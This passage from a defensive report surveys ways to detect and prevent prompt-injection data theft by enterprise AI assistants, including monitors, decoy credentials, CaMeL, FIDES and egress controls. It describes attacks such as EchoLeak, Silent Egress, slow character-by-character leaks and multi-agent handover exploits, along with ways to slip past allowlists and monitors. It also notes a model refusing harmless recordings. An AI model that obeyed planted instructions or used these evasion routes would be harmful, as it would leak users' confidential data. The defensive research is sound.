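From the top row to the bottom, the workload falls by 97%, from 160 alerts a day to five. Precision, the share of alerts that are real, hardly changes, because the detection rate falls almost as fast as the number of false alerts. The lower two rows depend on four events and one event, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Still, a firm should not assume that a stricter setting will make its alerts more trustworthy.

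Google's filter, which ignores accesses that colleagues share, cut the false-positive rate for detecting attacks on internal websites by a factor of more than 20 and nearly halved it for database tables. It brought no noticeable gain for documents, where using it would still risk hiding a theft carried out through many assistants at once. The filter might help more during an audit, when a whole team opens the same accounts, but a thief would also benefit most then from having those accesses ignored.

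### Monitoring only the most secret files

Suppose 1% of the firm's retrievals involve files with the highest sensitivity label, and half of all hijackings target those files. If the firm monitors only those files, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the retrievals it checks, it will raise 160 false alerts a day instead of 16,000. It will also miss the half of hijackings that target other files. With one hijacking a day, precision rises about fiftyfold, from 0.006% to 0.3%, because false alerts fall a hundredfold while detections fall by half.

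If the assumptions hold, this is a much better trade-off than raising the threshold. The false-positive rate could be lower for these files, because few people read them and the same people tend to return to them. It could also be higher, because every search that returned them by accident would count as crossing a boundary.

The firm gives up monitoring everything with a lower label or none, including the login code in the SearchLeak demonstration and an acquisition plan that nobody relabelled after the first draft. Attackers also gain a reason to look for drafts, meeting notes and emails about a secret project instead of the final document.

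### Letting a language model check first

A language model could read each alert before an analyst does and close the ones that look harmless. No published test seems to cover this use for retrieval alerts. The closest figures are for AlignmentCheck on whole sessions, and they vary widely between benchmarks. If Claude Sonnet 5.5 sent analysts 3.8% of false alerts, its rate for harmless AgentDojo runs, 160 alerts would become six. At 31.3%, its rate for harmless AgentDrift runs, 50 would remain, and review would take about 12 hours instead of 40.

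The higher figure is probably the better guide. More than a quarter of the harmless AgentDrift runs were hard negatives, written to look like attacks. The language model would review only alerts from the first monitor, so nearly all the harmless cases it reviewed would resemble attacks. Uber's detector for coding agents uses two language models in sequence, and analysts still judged 49% of its alerts to be false.

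In both benchmarks the model missed about one hijacking in eight. If it missed the same share of the hijackings that the first monitor caught, an initial detection rate of 90% would fall to about 79%, before counting any mistakes by the analysts. Multiplying by the 79% from Moosmann and colleagues' test as well would lower it to about 62%. Both calculations assume that the stages make mistakes independently.

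When Abbasi and colleagues repeated 492 of Claude's judgements, 3% came out differently. Claude also refused to answer 174 times on the AgentDojo recordings, and the software counted each refusal as an alarm. Excluding the refusals lowers the false-positive rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, so a company could remove some false alarms by handling refusals differently.

A more cautious design would have the model sort the alerts without closing any. No detections would be lost if analysts reached the end of the list, but two analysts would not get through all 160 alerts. The model could also collect the facts an analyst needs, which was the task that gave people in Moosmann and colleagues' test the most trouble. The researchers did not let them use AI, so the test does not show whether it would have helped.

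### What the firm would record about its staff

A monitor that checks whether a document fits the request has to read the request, and perhaps record it. At the invented firm, that means 200,000 requests a day, including some about things people would not tell their employer. One employee may want help with a letter about her cancer treatment, another with a complaint about his manager. Ordinary file-access logs would show only that someone opened a document.

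Google avoids much of this with Facade. Kantchelian and colleagues say that they use only data from company systems and leave out personal accounts and general browsing. They ignore meetings that staff have marked as private, and Facade does not read the documents. They explain their method to employees and check that certain categories of employee are not over-represented in the results. But Facade does not need the text of requests because it looks for people acting outside their usual work. A monitor would need to know what a finance director asked for to notice that her AI assistant had opened the acquisition plan for no good reason.

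A firm could limit the intrusion by having software compare the request with the documents, then delete the request after a few days and keep only the score, unless there is an alert. But some thefts come to light months later, when the deleted request would have helped investigators work out what happened.

False alarms further reduce employees' privacy, since each one leads an analyst to read what an innocent employee was doing. At 160 a day, there would be nearly 40,000 a year, or almost four per employee. In MITRE's test of ELICIT, administrative staff made up 10% of users but caused 39% of the false alarms. If the firm had the same pattern, analysts would review each administrative assistant's work about 15 times a year. Grouping alerts by employee would reduce the number of reviews, but each review would expose a week of someone's work instead of one session.

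Google's system looks for employees who may be doing something wrong. In a hijacked session the employee is the victim, so the firm could tell her about the alert straight away and ask whether she wanted the document. It could also leave her name out of the alert until an analyst has read the session and found a reason to contact her.

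## Would fixed rules, decoy documents or blocking do better?

A statistical monitor tries to recognise a theft from the choice of documents, and most of its alerts are for unusual but harmless retrievals. The alternatives work without recognising a theft. A fixed rule checks whether a session contains everything a theft would need, a decoy document triggers an alarm when anyone accesses it, and preventive controls limit what the assistant can reach or send even if nobody has noticed an attack.

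### A rule with three conditions

One simple rule raises an alarm when, within a session, the assistant reads text from outside the organisation, then retrieves a document above a set sensitivity label, and then tries to use an outbound channel. These steps correspond to the three parts of the lethal trifecta. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison advises people to avoid combining tools that make all three possible, because he does not expect the makers of language models to protect them.

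Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this advice into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should be able to do no more than two of three things in a session: read untrusted input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, Meta wants a person or another reliable check to approve the agent's actions.

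Below, the alarm rule runs on a hijacked session and a harmless one.

| | Hijacked session | Harmless session |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Answer the Leeds supplier's email about delivery" | "Send our outside lawyers the plan they asked for" |
| Outside text | Supplier's email, with planted instructions | Lawyers' email |
| Labelled document | Acquisition plan | Acquisition plan |
| Outbound attempt | Email to the attacker | Email to the law firm |
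| Alarm? | Yes | Yes |

The rule raises an alarm in both sessions because both contain everything a theft requires. It does not use the request or the recipient, the only things that distinguish the two sessions. But it raises no alarm when a search happens to return a confidential file to someone restructuring a spreadsheet, unless the session also includes both outside text and an attempt to send something out.

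Suppose that at the invented firm, 30% of sessions read outside text, 5% retrieve a document above the label, and 5% try to send something out. If these behaviors were independent, a rule that flagged sessions with all three, in any order, would raise an alarm in 150 of the 200,000 sessions a day. They are probably not independent, since lawyers and deal teams do all three as part of their jobs, so the true number could be several times higher. Nobody appears to have published these percentages for a real company.

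A rule that requires events in a set order might miss no-fetch leaks such as EchoLeak, in which one search returned the attacker's email along with the confidential material. Dropping the order requirement would cover such leaks and would also suit Copilot's audit record, which lacks a timestamp for each retrieval. But it would add false alarms, and the rule would still need to count an image address in an answer as an outbound attempt. No version of the rule catches the theft of an unlabelled document.

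A firm could also block the outbound action instead of raising an alarm. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested a similar but stricter rule on AgentDojo in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Once an agent had read untrusted text, the rule blocked many of its actions, even when no confidential document was involved. The share of harmless tasks that the agent completed fell from 84% to 42%, averaged over the benchmark's four settings. The three-condition rule should block fewer harmless tasks, because most office tasks don't need a highly classified document.

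### Decoy documents and fake passwords

A decoy works well against a human thief because honest staff have no reason to open it. An employee browsing folders can tell from the title "Acquisition plan, final" that the file has nothing to do with her work, so she leaves it alone.

A decoy has to resemble a real secret to attract a thief. Because an assistant's search matches by meaning, the decoy will also match many of the innocent questions that the real secret would. The employee restructuring a spreadsheet could get a fake plan for restructuring the company. That would raise a false alarm, and the assistant might also base its answer on the fake plan, leading her to believe that her office is about to close.

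Suppose the invented firm has 100,000 documents and adds 20 decoys. If the search returned every document equally often, decoys would make up about 320 of the 1.6 million retrievals a day. The real number could be much lower because most questions concern ordinary work, though no published test seems to have measured it. The firm could leave the decoys out of the search index, but then a hijacked assistant using the same index would never find them.

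Decoy documents may work better if they contain a marked fake secret and the alarm is raised only when that secret leaves the system. A harmless search may retrieve a fake password, but very few harmless emails contain one. If the fake password belongs to a real but empty account, an attempt to log in with it also reveals a theft that went undetected.

Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, tested fake secrets as a defense against the theft of credentials such as passwords and access keys. Their system keeps the real credentials in a separate store for the agent's tools and puts fakes in the text the model reads. To make convincing fakes, they counted how often each character follows another in each type of credential, added random noise to limit the influence of any single real credential, and generated new strings from the noisy counts.

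A detector then scores the agent's output for signs of a fake. Chauhan and Revankar set its threshold by scoring a separate set of harmless outputs and choosing a level that only a small share of them exceeds. This controls the false-positive rate as long as later outputs resemble that set. A company that gave its agent a new kind of work would have to check the threshold again.

They also estimate how likely a thief is to pick a fake. If the model's text contains *m* real credentials and *k* fakes, the thief picks one at random, and the detector misses a share β of leaked fakes, then

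$$P(\text{caught}) = \frac{k}{m + k}\,(1 - \beta)$$

With 5 real credentials, 15 fakes and a 1% miss rate, the system would catch 74% of thefts. The formula fails if the thief can tell which credentials are real, for example because a nearby line names the database that one of them opens. It also works poorly for documents, because a thief who wants the acquisition plan does not choose a file at random.

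A patient attacker could leak a secret one character at a time, so that no single reply looks suspicious. To catch this, Chauhan and Revankar trained a model to estimate how many bits each reply reveals about the secrets. Their system adds up the estimates and blocks the reply that brings the total to a limit (10 bits in the main test). One reply can add at most about 4.1 bits, so a reply that leaks a whole password would not reach the limit by itself, and the other detectors have to catch it.

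In a test on 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight attempts to leak something, the running total caught 90% of the conversations, typically around the ninth turn, and wrongly blocked nothing. Fake credentials alone caught 6%. With only 50 conversations, the true rate for the running total could be from 78% to 97%. Most of the conversations it missed had early leaks and ended before the total reached the limit.

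The system checks what the agent writes in its replies but not what it sends to its tools, which is the biggest gap for an office assistant. If the assistant emailed a password, it would send the password through an email tool, and the system would miss the theft. Chauhan and Revankar call this a severe blind spot and recommend applying the same checks to tool calls.

### Checking permission before the fetch

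Stricter permissions reduce what a hijacked assistant can reach. In Privacy Conductor, Thornton and colleagues put a gate between the assistant and the document store. A search first returns only the identifiers of possible matches. The gate then compares each document's label with the user's role and authorised connection to the person the document is about, and the system fetches only those that pass. The gate never uses the text of the request, so planted instructions cannot change its decision.

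With hand-written labels, the gate applied its policy correctly to all 2,520 test requests and allowed 259 of them. The 24 fictional people could therefore read an average of about 11 of the 105 documents each, and a hijacked assistant could steal only from the documents its user could read. In a company where old sharing links give everyone access to half the files, such a gate would greatly reduce the possible damage.

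Like any permission check, the gate would not stop the theft of a document the user is allowed to read. Thornton and colleagues assume that everyone involved acts in good faith, and did not test the gate against prompt injection.

Somebody also has to decide who may read what. A clinic can start from its list of which staff treat which patients, but most offices have no such list. Handing the decision to a language model would be risky. Thornton and colleagues tested seven model configurations on 214 cases based on American court rulings about medical privacy. The most accurate one matched the rulings in 87.8% of cases but permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited.

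### Tracking where data came from and where it may go

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, lets an assistant read outside text but prevents that text from adding steps to the task. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain, it divides the work between two language models. A planning model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program. For "Send my manager a summary of today's email", the program might look like this:

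```
emails  = read_email(date="today")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these", emails)
send_email(to="manager", body=summary)
```

The quarantined model reads the emails but cannot call any tools. An email that tells it to find the acquisition plan cannot start a search, because the program has no step that searches for files. The attacker can still corrupt the summary. CaMeL also records where each piece of data came from and can refuse to send it to anyone not allowed to read it.

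CaMeL should therefore prevent sweeps and targeted fetches when the user's request does not call for a file search. Its checks on recipients also cover no-fetch leaks, which a retrieval monitor cannot detect.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which one agent delegates work to several others. Across five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on every agent. Most of the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL, though the researchers warn that stronger attacks might have succeeded.

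The few remaining attacks all relied on one agent trusting untrusted data that another passed to it. In the researchers' demonstration, someone plants instructions in a database of job applicants, and a user asks for a summary on Slack. The agent that reads the database treats its contents as untrusted. A second agent then puts the summary into a request to a third, which treats the whole request as coming from its user and emails the applicants' details to the attacker. When the researchers sent instructions and data between agents separately, no attack succeeded.

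CaMeL makes agents less useful because the planning model has to write the whole program before any data is read, so it struggles with requests such as "Do what my manager's email asks". On 112 industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Those tests used CaMeL without its rules about who may receive which data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning the rules on halves CaMeL's usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports results for an adapted version of CaMeL, which it used as a comparison for its own defence. None of 629 attacks on the adapted CaMeL succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 under SecureClaw's defence.

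Microsoft's FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, gives every piece of data two marks. One records whether it came from a trusted source, and the other records who may read it. When the agent combines two documents, only people who may read both can receive the result:

$$R(\text{summary}) = R(\text{document 1}) \cap R(\text{document 2})$$

If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read the other, the agent may send a summary of both only to Ben and Carla. FIDES also blocks important actions when untrusted text could have influenced the decision to take them. To keep the agent usable, FIDES hides untrusted text from the planning model and can have a quarantined model answer a narrow question about that text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting, since a yes or no gives an attacker very little room for instructions.

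The table compares FIDES with an ordinary agent, using GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The middle row shows the blunt blocking rule whose average penalty is given above. The attack counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues judged not to be real successes.

| Agent | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 152 |
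| Ordinary, with blocking | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 0 |
| FIDES, with blocking | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 0 |

FIDES completed 8 percentage points more of the tasks than the blunt rule on average, and 16 points more with OpenAI's o1, a stronger model from the same year. Newer models would probably narrow the gap with the ordinary agent further, as they did for CaMeL. AgentDojo's tasks are fairly scripted, though, and *AgentDyn* (2026) found that defences built on GPT-4o lost much more of their usefulness on tasks that change as the agent works.

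These controls also require extra computing. For agents that operate a computer screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a token overhead of 1.88 times for a CaMeL-style design and 29.6 times for a FIDES-style one, which sends the planning model the full history at every step.

Tracking can also miss leaks. Garby and colleagues show how a program could leak a secret through a step that CaMeL skips. Suppose a variable called "rich" starts as true, and the program changes it to false only if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, and CaMeL never marks the variable as secret. The program can then send an email if "rich" is still true, which reveals that the balance isn't low.

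A more important gap for an office assistant is that Costa and colleagues' tests of FIDES checked only the agent's tool calls and treated its replies to the user as harmless. EchoLeak sent data out through an image address in such a reply. Costa and colleagues say a developer can check replies too, and an assistant whose answers can load images would need that.

### Controlling what leaves

A company can also control outbound traffic without changing how the assistant works. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent that automatically previews web pages. In the test, a user asks for a summary of a page whose title, description or text contains hidden instructions. The instructions make the agent send a secret, such as an access key, to the attacker's server as part of a web address.

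The agent made such a request in 423 of 480 runs, or 88% (the paper's summary gives the probability as about 0.89). In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer shown to the user looked normal, so a check on the answer alone would have missed them.

The setup favoured the attacker because Lan and colleagues used one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, and placed the secret directly in its working text. The 88% figure is therefore weak evidence about current commercial assistants, but the point about checking answers applies to any agent that can make web requests.

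They also report a false-positive rate of zero, because the agent never contacted the attacker's server in 120 runs with clean pages. This shows that the planted instructions caused the requests, but the test did not measure how often a filter would block legitimate traffic, since it included no ordinary business requests to outside servers. Even the true rate of contact with the attacker's server on clean pages could be as high as 3%, because 120 runs are too few to rule that out.

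In a smaller test with 30 runs for each defence, a warning in the agent's instructions cut successful leaks from 100% to 67%, and marking web text as untrusted made no difference. Allowing only approved web domains stopped every leak. There were also no leaks with a filter for random-looking strings, but the agent never tried to send anything in those runs, so the filter had nothing to block.

The list of approved domains worked because the attacker's server was obviously not on it. Lan and colleagues note that attackers can send data through a legitimate site they have broken into or a trusted site that forwards visitors elsewhere. They can also split a secret into pieces. When the agent sent a key in four parts, the first request contained recognisable sensitive data in 26% of runs, down from 97%.

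Email is harder to restrict than web traffic, because a sales team has to write to people the company has never dealt with. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a company permits email at all, planted instructions can make an agent send sensitive data in a plausible message.

### Hold, ask or record

An alert to an analyst comes too late to stop most of these thefts. In EchoLeak, the browser sends the data while it displays the answer, before even an idle analyst could finish reading the alert.

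To prevent a theft, the monitor has to hold the agent's action before any data leaves. The employee using the agent is usually the best person to decide what happens next, since she knows what she asked for and who was meant to receive it. How the monitor should respond depends mostly on whether data is about to leave and whether she is there to answer.

| Situation | Response | If the alarm is false |
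|---|---|---|
| Odd retrieval, no outbound attempt | Record it | The employee notices nothing |
| All three conditions met, employee present | Hold the message and ask her | She loses a few seconds |
| All three conditions met during a scheduled task | Hold the message until she returns | A report arrives late |
| Document that must never leave the company | Block the message | Someone has to arrange an exception |

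The firm has to ask employees rarely, or they will approve everything. Meta warns about users who confirm without thinking, as do Costa and colleagues. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of retrievals and asked about each one, every employee at the invented firm would get an average of 1.6 questions a day. The three-condition rule's 150 daily alarms would mean about one question per employee every 67 working days, but they would not be spread evenly. If 500 lawyers, salespeople and deal-makers got all of them, each would have a question every three or four days.

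*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) describes one way to ask the user for approval less often. Its system holds an outbound request, asks the user only if the agent has not sent that item to that recipient before, and stores the answer. An employee who approves sending the acquisition plan to the law firm would not be asked about that again, but would still be asked if the agent tried to send the plan to a stranger.

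*PrivacyFlow* (2026) tries to remove the sensitive part of a message, make it less precise or mask it, and asks the user only if none of these works. It blocks high-risk disclosures of other people's data, however useful they would be.

The approval question should name the document and the recipient, because an attacker can supply an innocent-sounding reason. Lan and colleagues doubt that users could judge a request described as "connectivity verification". Approval must also cover every outbound channel. Copilot Cowork normally shows a preview before it sends an email, but PromptArmor's attack avoided approval by sending the message to the user's own address.

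A retrieval can also trigger a restriction without raising an alarm. Meta suggests that an agent could browse the web freely, then lose its ability to communicate externally once it opens internal systems. An assistant could lose the same ability when it retrieves a highly classified document. The employee would still get her answer, and would need to start a new session or give approval only if she wanted to send something out.

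### What retrieval monitoring adds to prevention

If outbound controls stop most thefts, the retrieval monitor no longer has to be fast, and analysts can review its records weekly instead of checking each alert as it arrives. The records are most useful after a breach. Once a company knows which email carried the planted instructions, it can find every session that retrieved that email and list the other documents retrieved in those sessions. The outbound log may not show what the thief took, because it may contain only encoded text or four-character fragments. The list of documents limits what the thief could have taken, if investigators also check the chat history the assistant could use.

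Retrieval records can also reveal wrong permissions. A gate like Privacy Conductor's enforces its policy even when the policy is mistaken, so if an old label lets the whole company read a salary file, the gate will let any employee's assistant retrieve it. A monitor that compares whoever retrieves the file with its usual readers would flag an engineer whose assistant keeps retrieving it, and the company could correct the label.

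Preventive controls cover the routes their designers thought of. The download links in PromptArmor's attack and the handover between agents in Peters-Gill and colleagues' demonstration each got around a check that worked as designed. A monitor might still flag an unusual document in such a session, unless the user had asked for it.

This works best if the monitor and the preventive controls use different information. If both rely on sensitivity labels, one wrong label makes both fail. A monitor based on who normally reads a document, as in Google's Facade, could still flag retrieval of an acquisition plan mislabelled Public.
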